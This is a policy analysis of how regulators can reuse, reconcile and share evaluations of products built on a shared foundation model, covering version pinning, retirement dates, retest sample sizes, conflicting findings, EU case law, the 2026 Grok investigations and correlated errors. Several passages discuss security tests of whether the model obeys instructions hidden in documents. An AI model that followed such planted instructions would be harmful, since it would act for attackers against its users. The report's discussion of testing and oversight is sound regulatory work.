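Under Colorado's statute, a company that makes a component counts as a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted for the component to be part of a covered decision tool, but not if someone built the component in without the company's actual knowledge. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between suppliers and employers according to their share in the violation, and neither side can use a contract to shift liability for its own acts to the other. M's developer would probably escape responsibility for the CV-screening tool if it sold only general access and never learned of the use. This gives it a reason not to ask its customers what they are building, although a regulator tracing a fault through several hiring tools would need that information.

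## Whether a finding still holds for another version, configuration or use

A supervisor with few engineers will want to use other people's results. Suppose a device regulator in one country has recorded that a triage tool built on Model M recognised 95% of the emergencies in a test. A regulator in a neighbouring country then receives an application for a different triage tool built on M, and the maker attaches the first regulator's finding. The second regulator has to decide how much of that finding applies to the new tool. The first regulator faces the same problem when the maker of the original tool moves it to a newer version of M.

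### A check in four steps

The regulator can compare the tested product with the product under review on four points.

| Step | What to compare | How the triage finding could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same model version | The exact version name, the host that ran it and the date of the test | The tested tool ran on last year's M |
| Same configuration | Prompt, data sources, filters, connected tools | The tested tool could ask ten questions; the new one stops at four |
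| Same population | The people in the test, and how common emergencies were among them | The test covered adults; a children's hospital will use the new tool |
| Same question | What the tester measured, and the pass mark | The tester counted missed emergencies; the regulator is worried about false alarms |

Checking the version is quick if the tester recorded it. A fine-tuned copy counts as a different version, even if the product maker still calls it M, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

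A finding can stop holding when the population changes, even if the tool works as before. The triage tool that wrongly flagged a tenth of non-emergency patients was right in about one in six of its flags at a hospital where 20 of every 1,000 arrivals were emergencies. On a telephone advice line where 2 in every 1,000 callers have emergencies, fewer than one in fifty of its flags would be correct, and the staff would soon ignore them.

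Two authorities may use the same word while asking different questions, which makes the mismatch easy to overlook. For example, a bank's validators may call the loan assistant accurate because it copies applicants' incomes correctly, while a consumer regulator wants to know whether the refusal letters give accurate reasons.

If the product fails one of the steps, the regulator need not discard the finding. If the tester recorded enough detail, the regulator can ask whether that difference could plausibly change this particular result. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FDA that an evaluation should identify where a system performs reliably, where it does not and what remains uncertain. Other authorities could reuse a finding written that way much more safely than one that records only a pass.

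### Which kinds of evidence carry over

| Evidence | Another product on the same version of M | The same product on a new version of M |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about training data | Holds, except for data added in fine-tuning | Holds for whatever data the versions share |
| Security tests | A weakness probably holds; a pass does not | A weakness may hold; retest |
| General capability scores | A rough guide | Needs new scores |
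| Refusal behaviour | Weak guide | Weak guide |
| Error rates by subgroup | Hardly carries over | Retest |
| Clinical accuracy | Does not carry over | Retest |

Facts about training data carry over best because a prompt or filter can't change which websites the developer copied. A data protection authority's finding about the training run therefore applies equally to all five products, although its legal effect may differ for each.

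A security test of M is more informative about other products when it finds a fault than when it finds none. If a tester shows that M obeys instructions hidden in a document, every supervisor of a product built on M has reason to suspect the same fault until the maker demonstrates a defence. But fifty failed attacks on M are weak evidence that a loan assistant that reads bank statements is secure, because each document source or connected tool gives an attacker a new way in.

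General capability scores measure what M can do under favourable conditions. A product built on M may do worse, or better if, for example, it passes arithmetic to a calculator. After reading the FDA's discussion paper, the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects that a model's own scores will rarely be enough to prove a device competent, because prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails, workflow and the user interface all affect performance. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a similar warning from the 2026 International AI Safety Report that current techniques often fail to predict real-world performance, because test scores are inflated or test conditions differ from real ones.

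Refusals are less stable because they have several sources. M may decline to discuss an overdose because of its training, a filter run by the developer or cloud host, or an instruction in the product's own prompt. The product maker directly controls only the prompt. Filters can have a large effect. In the British AI Airlock trial, active safeguards roughly halved the share of notes that may have gone beyond the product's purpose.

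Error rates by subgroup depend on the prompt, the people and the model together. The HR firm's two prompts gave different impact ratios with the same version of M, and the leading models that Karvonen and Marks tested in 2025 showed clear racial gaps once the prompt included a real company's details. A change of model can reverse the direction of a gap, as it did for some of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' 2026 study. A regulator that relied on the result for the oldest model would have looked for harm to the wrong group in those newer models.

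Clinical accuracy is the finding least likely to carry over, because it depends on the version, configuration and use, and also on the staff. Wilson Sonsini notes that, for some uses, the FDA thinks it may be right to measure how well the human and the AI perform together. A triage tool that experienced nurses correct twice a day may harm patients in a hospital where temporary staff accept every suggestion.

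### Version names and what stays fixed

The version check assumes that a version name always refers to the same model, which is true of some names. For example, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights and configuration behind a model ID never change, and that an updated model gets a new ID. Engineers call such a version pinned.

Other names float, meaning the provider can point them at a newer model. Google offers "auto-updated" names that always point to its latest stable model. In Anthropic's coding tool, short names such as "opus" update over time, so a user who wants a fixed version has to give the full name. If the HR firm's software calls M by a floating name, the CV-screening tool can change without anyone at the firm changing it.

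Anthropic keeps the weights of a pinned version constant but may change the systems around them, including the safety classifiers, the software that routes requests and the method of choosing each word. It says such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. A difference that is minor for most customers might matter for a triage tool if a stricter classifier starts blocking descriptions of self-harm.

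The maker can also lose control of a setting. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026 no longer includes "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers. A test protocol that fixes the temperature cannot run unchanged on that interface.

### Withdrawal and notice

Developers retire old versions to free computing capacity for new ones. The promises they publish about notice differ considerably.

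| Developer | Notice before withdrawal | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | Safety or compliance concerns can shorten it |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Cloud hosts that run the models themselves set their own dates |
| Google | Announces the date once the next stable version is out | Blocks new access one month before the date |

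These versions do not last long. OpenAI plans to shut down its GPT-5 snapshot of 7 August 2025 on 11 December 2026, after sixteen months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, lasted exactly a year, and customers had 60 days to move. The FDA took almost three months to clear UpDoc, the insulin device. If a device maker needed a new clearance to replace its model, 60 days would be too short for a review of that length, even without the testing before it.

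Fine-tuning doesn't protect a product maker from a model's retirement, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with their base models. A cloud host may also upgrade deployments before the developer's deadline. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, lists a Microsoft schedule under which standard deployments of GPT-4o would start upgrading automatically on 9 March 2026, three weeks before they retired.

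Withdrawing a model can also make old findings impossible to check. An employment regulator may receive a complaint in 2027 about a ranking from 2025, when an outsider may no longer be able to run the version that produced it. Access can also close before a model is withdrawn. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, so a supervisor without such an account could not repeat a test on a model that products were still using.

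Some developers keep the old weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models for the long term and hopes to make past ones public again, so an authority with the power to demand access might still get it. A product's maker should still keep its own records. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both its hosted prompts and its testing platform, and a firm that kept its only copies of its prompts or tests there would lose part of the evidence about its own product.

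### How many cases a retest needs

Suppose the triage tool recognises 95% of emergencies on the old version of M and only 92% on the new one. Missed emergencies would rise from 5 in 100 to 8 in 100. The number of emergencies the maker has to run through each version to detect such a fall is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, 0.95 and 0.92. Setting z₁ to 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the versions are equally good. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the fall if it is real. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,060 emergencies per version.

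With 200 cases per version, the chance of detecting the fall is only about 23%. A maker could run this test in good faith, find no significant difference and report that nothing had changed. Even if both versions scored 95% on 200 cases each, the new one could still be about four points worse. A regulator should therefore ask the maker to show that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin, which is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference.

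To detect a fall of one percentage point, from 95% to 94%, the maker needs about 8,200 emergencies per version. If it collects its 1,060 emergencies from ordinary hospital records, with 20 emergencies per 1,000 arrivals, it has to search 53,000 records. If the regulator wants the same assurance for older patients or for speakers of a minority language, the maker needs about 1,060 emergencies from each of those groups.

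Running the same cases through both versions can reduce the number of cases needed, because the maker can compare the two answers to each one. Suppose the new version is wrong on 5% of cases where the old one was right, and right on 2% where the old one was wrong. Accuracy still falls by three points, but about 610 cases are enough to detect the fall. The maker doesn't need access to the old version if it kept the old answer to each case. If it has only the overall 95% score, it needs the larger number of cases.

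### Pinning, notice and scheduled retests

Pinning a product to one model version is the easiest way to keep a finding valid, and every supervisor can reasonably expect it of a product that affects people's health, credit or jobs. But a pinned product keeps the old version's security weaknesses after the developer has fixed them in the new one, and the developer's retirement date for the old version still applies. With an open-weight model, the product's maker can avoid that date by keeping its own copy, but then has to run and secure it.

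A contractual notice period is easy to write down and gives the maker time to test. A large bank may get more than the standard period, and OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. The HR firm will probably get the published terms. The notice also has to reach the right company. Anthropic advises customers on cloud platforms to check the dates that apply to them instead of relying on an email, so a maker that buys M through a host should assign someone to check them.

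Device makers need to retest regularly to catch changes that nobody announces. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA's idea is to repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change to the underlying model. Lenz points out that American quality rules require device makers to verify a product again after a design change, but that a generative device's performance may drift even when its design stays the same.

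In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to detect unexpected changes a cloud provider made to a model. This could work well for sudden changes. However, if each nightly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the device maker will investigate about 18 false alarms a year, unless it sets a stricter limit and accepts that it will detect small drops in performance later. The labour also depends on who marks the answers. If clinicians do it and need five minutes per case, each reviewer will take about 88 hours to mark 1,060 cases, which is feasible once a year but impossible every night.

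The maker should compare each new version with the original thresholds. If it compares each version only with the previous one and allows a one-point drop each time, the triage tool can fall from 95% to 90% over five updates without failing a test.

### Change plans agreed in advance

The FDA lets a device maker describe certain future changes in its application and then make them without applying again. The agency calls this a predetermined change control plan, and the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, earlier FDA draft guidance asked for the metrics, the statistical analysis and the performance targets that a revised algorithm must meet. Later guidance also covers how the maker will inform users and return to the previous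 version, and what will trigger a check on real-world performance, according to Mondaq.

For the triage tool, the plan might allow its maker to move to the next version of M if the updated tool performs no more than a set margin worse than the original on the same emergencies, both overall and for each listed group of patients. The maker would tell the hospitals a month ahead and restore the old version if nurses' corrections rose above an agreed rate. It can't restore a version the developer has already retired, so it has to switch early in the notice period the developer gives before retirement.

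Such a plan requires the maker to know what will change. Hall Render sees a tension here because changes to foundation models, prompts and retrieved documents are hard to specify in advance. The triage tool's maker can name the test that the next M must pass, but it can't predict that the next M will give longer answers and start reassuring patients in a way no test case covers.

In Question 24 of its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate updates that the foundation model's developer initiates. According to Arnold & Porter, the approaches to changes in general range from a note in the device maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. The agency has not chosen among them.

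A sensible dividing line would be whether the original tests still cover what the product does. If the maker moves from one pinned version to another and the tool passes the same tests on enough cases, the maker should only need to record the change in its files and notify the hospitals. If the new version can order blood tests, the original tests don't cover that ability, and the FDA should review it first. Neither approach works for changes to a developer's filters or routing, because the maker learns of them only when its results change. For those, a regulator can ask for little more than frequent retesting and a fallback that does not depend on M.

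Employment and banking supervisors do not issue approvals that could include a plan for later changes. Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, but a change that the maker planned in its original assessment does not count as one. The HR firm will assess its own tool and write its own list of planned changes, so an authority may first read that list when investigating a complaint.

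## Duplicated findings, contradictory findings and faults that no one finds

Suppose four supervisors have each examined a product built on Model M and recorded that M ignores instructions hidden in documents. A fifth supervisor, who is about to examine the CV-screening tool, would find this somewhat reassuring. It should reassure them more if all four teams ran their own tests than if one team ran a test and the other three cited it.

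### When four passes amount to one

Suppose experience with similar models suggests a 20% chance that M has the fault. The test catches the fault 60% of the time if it exists, and never raises a false alarm. After one pass, the chance that M still has the fault is:

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or about 9%

If four teams test independently and M passes every time, all four must have missed the fault for it to be there:

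(0.2 × 0.4⁴) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4⁴ + 0.8) = 0.00512 ÷ 0.80512, or about 0.6%

If three of the four supervisors copied the result, the chance stays at 9%, about fourteen times as high. A list of findings would look the same in both situations.

Most real repetition falls in between, because testers tend to share habits. Suppose all four teams write their hidden instructions in English, and a quarter of the possible faults appear only in other languages. Each team catches 80% of the rest, so each test still catches 60% overall. Four tests leave about a 6% chance of a missed fault, and a hundred more English tests would hardly lower it. If one of the four teams switched to other languages and caught 80% of the faults there, the chance would fall to about 1.4% for the same work.

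A supervisor who records a pass should therefore record who ran the test and which cases they used. If the result came from another authority's file, the record should name that authority.

### When repetition is worth paying for

In the example with fully independent tests, passing a second test lowers the chance of a hidden fault from 9% to 4%, a third to 1.6% and a fourth to 0.6%. Each test costs about as much as the one before but lowers the chance by less. The fourth may still be worthwhile for the triage tool, where a missed fault could kill someone, but it is hardly worthwhile for a tool that drafts staff newsletters.

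Repeating an assessment is also useful when the original tester had an interest in the result or may have made mistakes. The New York State Comptroller's auditors carefully reviewed published bias audits that city staff had already checked, and found problems the staff had missed without needing new data.

Asking M's developer the same factual questions again mostly just costs money. If five authorities each send the same forty questions about training data, the developer writes 200 answers and the authorities read them all, but together they learn only forty facts. The answers may differ slightly in wording, and someone then has to work out whether the difference matters. An authority with few engineers runs fewer tests because of this extra work.

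### Why two findings may disagree

Supervisors can also reach opposite conclusions about the same product. There are five common causes, and they call for different responses.

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Different legal questions | A notified body certifies the triage tool; a data protection authority finds that the developer trained M unlawfully | Let both findings stand |
| Different versions or configurations | One authority tested the CV-screening tool before the HR firm changed its prompt, another afterwards | Run the four-step check |
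| Different thresholds | Both authorities find that the triage tool misses 4% of emergencies; one allows 5%, the other 3% | Treat the limit as a policy choice |
| Chance | Each authority tests 200 loan applications; one finds 8 errors, the other 12 | Test more cases, or report a range |
| Real disagreement | Two authorities read the same records and draw opposite conclusions | Look for a test that would separate the two explanations |

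Findings that answer different legal questions can still place conflicting demands on a firm. An equality body might want the HR firm to measure how its tool treats ethnic minorities, while a data protection authority objects to the firm holding data on applicants' ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) partly resolves this conflict. It added Article 4a to the AI Act, letting makers and deployers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

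Supervisors can reach opposite findings by chance. Suppose the loan assistant makes an error in exactly 5% of cases, and two supervisors each allow at most 5%. Each tests 200 cases, so the assistant passes with ten errors or fewer. Each supervisor has about a 58% chance of passing it and a 42% chance of failing it. They will therefore disagree about 49% of the time (2 × 0.58 × 0.42), even though they use the same method on the same product and neither makes a mistake.

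This happens because the true rate is right at the limit. If the assistant erred in 2% of cases, both supervisors would pass it more than 99% of the time. Ten errors in 200 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 9%, so a supervisor could report that range and call the result undecided. If one supervisor found 8 errors and the other 24, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. The supervisors should then compare versions, configurations and applicants.

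Supervisors really disagree if their findings still conflict after they have ruled out the other causes. Suppose loan officers follow 98% of the assistant's recommendations. A bank examiner might conclude that the recommendations are good, while a data protection authority might conclude that no person is really making the decision. Both explanations fit the same records. The test with invented faulty applications would help to show which is right, and both authorities could use the results of a single run.

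### A bank with two linked credit models

Some contradictions come from the law itself, and supervisors can't remove them by testing better. In March 2026, the European Central Bank described such a case in an own-initiative opinion on the draft of the Regulation.

A large bank may use an internal model to estimate how many borrowers will default, and so how much capital it must hold against losses. It also uses a credit-scoring model to decide who gets a loan. EU banking law requires the internal model to play an essential role in approving credit, so the bank can't show its supervisor one estimate of risk and lend on another. However, the AI Act treats AI that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not the internal models used to calculate capital requirements. The prudential supervisor therefore assesses the internal model and the market surveillance authority assesses the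 scoring model, most likely at different times.

Suppose both models use the number of years an applicant has lived at their current address, because frequent movers default more. In 2028 the market surveillance authority finds that this factor disadvantages recent immigrants and tells the bank to remove it from the scoring model. If the bank keeps it in the internal model, the two models will differ, and the European Central Bank may ask whether the internal model still plays an essential role in lending. If the bank removes it from both, the internal model will predict defaults less accurately, and the European Central Bank may object.

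This dispute would directly involve the loan assistant, because the assistant gives M a score from a statistical formula. M's developer would have no part in the dispute, and no test of M would help resolve it.

Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities that supervise banks in the euro area's supervisory system must report anything of potential interest to the European Central Bank (ECB). There is no equivalent provision for information going the other way. As its main proposal, the ECB asked for an explicit legal basis for passing supervisory information to those authorities where they need to know it, subject to professional secrecy. It wanted a similar arrangement for national banking supervisors. It also saw merit in extending the reporting duty to cover market surveillance authorities that supervise banks under the AI Act but are not banking supervisors. The information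 might cover how a bank manages the risks of its AI systems.

It wrote that even with proper information exchange, the root cause "would not be completely resolved", because the bank would still have to satisfy two sets of requirements. In the example, the two authorities could read each other's files and still want different things from the same formula. Exchanging information would mainly let them discover the conflict before the bank had rebuilt its model twice.

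The legislators did not take up the proposal. The Regulation does not change Article 74 of the AI Act, which contains the one-way duty to report, or Article 78, which covers confidentiality. The legislators urged authorities in recital 4 to avoid overlaps and divergent enforcement, but a recital does not authorise anyone to share files. The new Article 77, however, requires market surveillance authorities and national bodies that protect fundamental rights to exchange information where necessary. An equality body therefore has a clearer route to cooperation on a credit-scoring model than the European Central Bank has.

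The European Central Bank had also asked the legislators to exclude simple statistical formulas, such as logistic regression, from the high-risk category for credit scoring, since they are easy to explain. The Regulation contains no such exclusion. The exclusion would have ended the conflict for many ordinary scoring models, but probably not for the loan assistant, because it did not cover formulas that form part of a more complex AI system.

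There may be a gap here as well as a conflict. The AI Act presumes that a bank meeting certain duties under financial services law also meets the similar duties under the Act. The European Central Bank welcomed this because it spares banks double reporting, but pointed out that prudential supervisors generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of the AI Act. If the market surveillance authority relies on the presumption and the prudential supervisor looks only at the bank's soundness, both could miss a breach that harms borrowers without threatening the bank.

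### The investigations of Grok

The bank example is still hypothetical because the high-risk duties have not begun, but in 2026 several authorities did examine one model at the same time. In early January, media reported that people were using the Grok account on the social network X to create and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Grok is xAI's model and chatbot, and X had built it into its platform.

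Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission followed on 26 January, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), announced its investigations on 3 February. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), the lead EU regulator for X's processing of personal data, notified X of its inquiry on 16 February.

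| Authority | Law | Company | What it is examining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | X | Whether X assessed and limited the risk of illegal content on its platform |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X | Whether X assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok on its platform in the EU |
| ICO | UK data protection law | X and xAI | Whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built safeguards into Grok |
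| Data Protection Commission | GDPR | X | Whether X had a lawful basis, designed the service to protect personal data and assessed the impact beforehand |

*European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies the Commission's legal basis as Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* mentions criminal proceedings in France.

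The authorities coordinated mostly in pairs. Ofcom and the ICO kept in close contact and already worked together in a forum of British digital regulators. The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* reports that Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supported the Commission's case as the national coordinator for X's EU establishment. The Irish data protection inquiry is separate, according to Irish Legal News' *New DPC investigation into Grok deepfake scandal*, so two Irish authorities were working on the same images in different proceedings.

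All four cases concern whether safeguards were adequate, but each law sets a different test. Ofcom could conclude that X removed illegal images quickly enough, while the ICO concluded that xAI should never have released an image tool with so few restrictions. These findings would be compatible, though newspapers would probably report them as a disagreement between regulators.

The four investigations also left a gap. Ofcom (2026) said that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. Ofcom could therefore examine an illegal image posted on X, but not the creation of the same image in the standalone Grok service. The exception is pornography, for which the service must check users' ages, and Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI over this. Of the four announcements,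 only the ICO's lists xAI as a subject of investigation.

Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. It also ran a behavioural audit in February and March, using its own accounts and devices, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records one result, that in certain circumstances accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could still see age-restricted pornography. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

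On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content without making findings on them. Nine months after opening the case, it had not issued even a provisional decision on the images. The ICO had said at the outset that it had not yet reached a view on whether either company had broken the law.

The AI Act's ban on systems that produce such images now also applies, and the AI Office enforces it for AI built into a very large platform. The Act requires the AI Office to coordinate with those who enforce the Digital Services Act, including others in the Commission. But officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other, so the Commission could ask X for the same documents twice.

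### How EU law handles overlapping cases

The EU's Court of Justice has set some rules for such overlaps. Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt, decided in July 2023, arose after the German competition authority prohibited Facebook from combining users' data from other services and websites without their consent. The authority reasoned, in part, that the practice breached the GDPR, which it does not enforce. Meta objected that only a data protection authority could decide that.

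The Court allowed a competition authority to examine GDPR compliance where this is necessary to establish an abuse of market power. The competition authority must check whether the competent data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it may not depart from that ruling, though it may draw its own conclusions under competition law. If the scope of the ruling is unclear, or the data protection authority is still investigating, the competition authority must consult the data protection authority and may have to wait for its decision. If the data protection authority raises no objection or doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority may proceed.

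The Court based these duties on sincere cooperation, a general principle of EU law, so they probably apply beyond competition cases. Once makers of high-risk tools have to declare that their products comply with data protection law, a market surveillance authority may want to check the HR firm's declaration. It should then follow any decision the competent data protection authority has made about the tool. The ruling is less useful for the bank with two credit models, because each authority applies its own law and neither interprets the other's.

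Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing someone again for an offence after a final decision. Lawyers call this principle *ne bis in idem*. Large administrative fines can count as punishment under it.

The bpost case of March 2022 concerned rebates that Belgium's postal operator gave its customers. The postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million for discrimination, but a court annulled the fine because the rebates were not discriminatory. Meanwhile, the competition authority fined bpost about €37.4 million over the same rebates for abusing its dominant position. The Court of Justice held that a second case over the same facts limits the Charter right not to be tried or punished twice, but that the law may allow this if the two laws pursue different legitimate aims. Clear rules must let the company foresee that both authorities might act and that they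 will coordinate. The authorities must also coordinate in practice and act within a short time of each other, and the combined penalties must be proportionate to the seriousness of the offences.

Nordzucker, decided on the same day, concerned two authorities enforcing the same law. Germany's competition authority had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million over a cartel, and Austria's authority brought a case over the cartel's conduct in Austria. The Court held that the Austrian case could proceed if the German decision had not covered the cartel's aims or effects in Austria. If it had, the Austrian authority could not punish the company again, because both authorities pursued the same aim.

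Under bpost, a data protection authority and a market surveillance authority could both fine the HR firm over the same biased ranking from the CV-screening tool, provided they coordinate. Under Nordzucker, market surveillance authorities in Spain and Italy could probably each fine the firm for harm to applicants in their own country, but Italy could not punish it again for harm that the Spanish fine already covered.

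*Ne bis in idem* protects a company only from being punished twice for the same conduct, so regulators could still fine both M's developer and the HR firm for their parts in one fault. An order to change a product usually isn't a punishment, so the principle would not protect the bank from incompatible instructions about its credit models.

### What a firm can do where no such rule exists

The Court's rules do not cover conflicts between EU and American authorities, and the UK and the US have no general rule that one regulator must follow another's finding. Suppose the triage tool's maker sells it in both the UK and the US. The British regulator might want the tool to flag more patients because it misses too many emergencies, while the American regulator might want it to flag fewer because nurses have begun to ignore the flags.

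The maker should first put both findings through the four-step check, in case the conflict is not real. It can also send each regulator the other's finding and waive confidentiality so that the two can discuss the conflict, as companies often do when several competition authorities review the same merger. Regulators who aren't allowed to discuss a product without its maker's consent can't settle the conflict between them until the maker gives it.

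If one setting satisfies both regulators, the maker can adopt it. For example, a tool that misses 3% of emergencies complies with both a 3% limit and a 5% limit. Otherwise the maker can sell a different configuration in each country, but each configuration needs its own evidence and new tests whenever the developer replaces M.

When two authorities in one country give incompatible orders, the firm can ask one of them for more time, switch off the disputed function or go to court. An order it doesn't challenge before the appeal deadline may become final while the regulators are still talking. British courts can review a regulator's decision, and an American court can sometimes pause a lawsuit until the responsible agency has given its view. A large bank can afford to go to court, but the HR firm may find it cheaper to leave one of the markets, which ends the conflict without a decision on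 which regulator was right.

### Faults that appear only across sectors

When findings contradict each other, someone can at least see that there is a problem, but when a fault is spread over several sectors, every supervisor's file may look normal.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for both a loan and a job interview, and all of them deserve both. The bank's loan assistant wrongly refuses 5% of them, and an employer's CV-screening tool wrongly rejects 10%. If the errors are unrelated, about 50 people are turned down by both. If M causes both tools to mark down the same life histories, such as a year abroad caring for a parent, the number could be as high as 500. In both cases, the banking supervisor sees an error rate of 5% and the employment regulator sees 10%. Neither has the other's list of names, and data protection law limits how far they can combine the lists.

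Researchers call the use of one system by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the method each firm would have used alone. When firms err independently, a good applicant whom one firm overlooks has a fair chance at the next.

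Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Picking on the Same Person?* They found that when systems shared training data, the same people were reliably more likely to receive bad outcomes from all of them. The results were mixed for tools that use one foundation model for different tasks, as the bank's and the employer's do. How the model was adapted significantly affected how much the errors overlapped. The 500 in the example is therefore an upper limit, and a supervisor has no basis for assuming a figure close to it without a test.

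*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), examined commercial systems for text, images and speech on eleven data sets. Some people received wrong results from every available system. Improvements to one system mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. A regulator that saw each product's accuracy rise could therefore miss people who still received wrong results from all of them.

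Using models from different developers may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Supervisors' tests are also affected, because two authorities that use different language models to mark a product's answers may overlook the same bad ones.

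One fault in M can also look like several unrelated faults. Suppose M sometimes reads 03/04 as 4 March when the writer meant 3 April. The hospital records the wrong date for a patient's last dose of medicine, the bank miscalculates when a loan ends, and the CV-screening tool reports an employment gap that never existed. Each supervisor receives two or three complaints a year and files them as clerical errors. Someone who saw all the complaints together would suspect M, and could confirm the fault in an afternoon by testing M on a few hundred dates.

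A supervisor could look for shared refusals without linking real people's records. It could invent 2,000 people who deserve both the loan and the interview, write a loan application and a CV for each, and run them through both tools. If the tools had error rates of 5% and 10% and their errors were unrelated, about ten people would fail both. If forty did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. M might still not be the cause, because the bank and the HR firm could have written similar preferences into their prompts. Repeating the test with another developer's model in both tools would help to show whether M was the cause. An unchanged result would not rule out M, however, because Kim and colleagues found that different models make correlated errors.

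In Europe, a data protection authority comes closest to having the power to run such a test, because both tools process personal data and the GDPR requires that data to be accurate. It would still need the bank's lending criteria and the employer's job description to judge which refusals were wrong. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission comes closest, but its statute excludes banks.

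## Arrangements for sharing evaluations between supervisors

The health, banking and employment regulators would quickly notice that Model M tends to misread dates if they compared their complaints. They could share complaints through several arrangements, but each must comply with secrecy law.

### Confidentiality and purpose limits

Firms often hand trade secrets to supervisors because the law compels them to. In return, confidentiality rules limit who may see the information, and purpose limits restrict what an authority may do with it. An official may therefore be allowed to read a file but not to act on it.

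Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing a risk and using their powers, and they must delete the data once they no longer need them. Both limits make it harder for other authorities to reuse test data. An authority that is investigating the CV-screening tool can't ask for a fuller test record just because a device regulator might want it later. If it closes the case in 2028 and deletes the HR firm's test data, an authority with a similar case in 2030 will find little more than the first authority's report.

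Article 78 still allows national authorities to exchange information in confidence with each other and with the Commission, but nobody may disclose it further without first consulting the authority that supplied it. The Article also preserves existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the provision works against disclosure in practice, and proposed giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms.

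If the Spanish market surveillance authority found in 2028 that M causes the CV-screening tool to mark down foreign qualifications, some other authorities would be much more likely than others to see the Spanish file.

| Who wants the file | What the AI Act offers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's market surveillance authority | Confidential exchange between national authorities | Italy must consult Spain before disclosing anything |
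| Spain's equality body | A right to request documents under Article 77 | It must need them for its own mandate |
| The European Central Bank | No route for a hiring tool | The legislators did not adopt the legal gateway it had asked for |
| The UK's data protection regulator | Exchange with authorities outside the EU | The two sides need a confidentiality agreement |

A stricter rule, Article 75a(8), covers information that the AI Office collects about the products it supervises, such as the developer's chatbot and hiring product. The Office may use that information only for the purposes of the AI Act. When the Office monitors a product with the help of outside experts, it must share what it learns with the relevant national authorities, but the same limit still applies. If the developer's records showed that the hiring product ranks women lower, a national authority could use the records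 to enforce the AI Act but not to open a discrimination case.

An equality body might get around this through Article 77, which lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents they need to carry out their mandates. The AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority for the hiring product, so the equality body could argue that the Office must answer such a request. The developer would reply that Article 75a(8) contains no exception. No court has yet decided which provision prevails.

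Published decisions avoid the problem. The European Parliament and Council require the AI Office to publish the decisions in which it accepts a company's commitments, finds a breach or closes a proceeding without finding one. Each decision must name the parties and give the main content, so any supervisor in the world could learn whether the hiring product had passed or failed, but probably couldn't see the test data behind the result.

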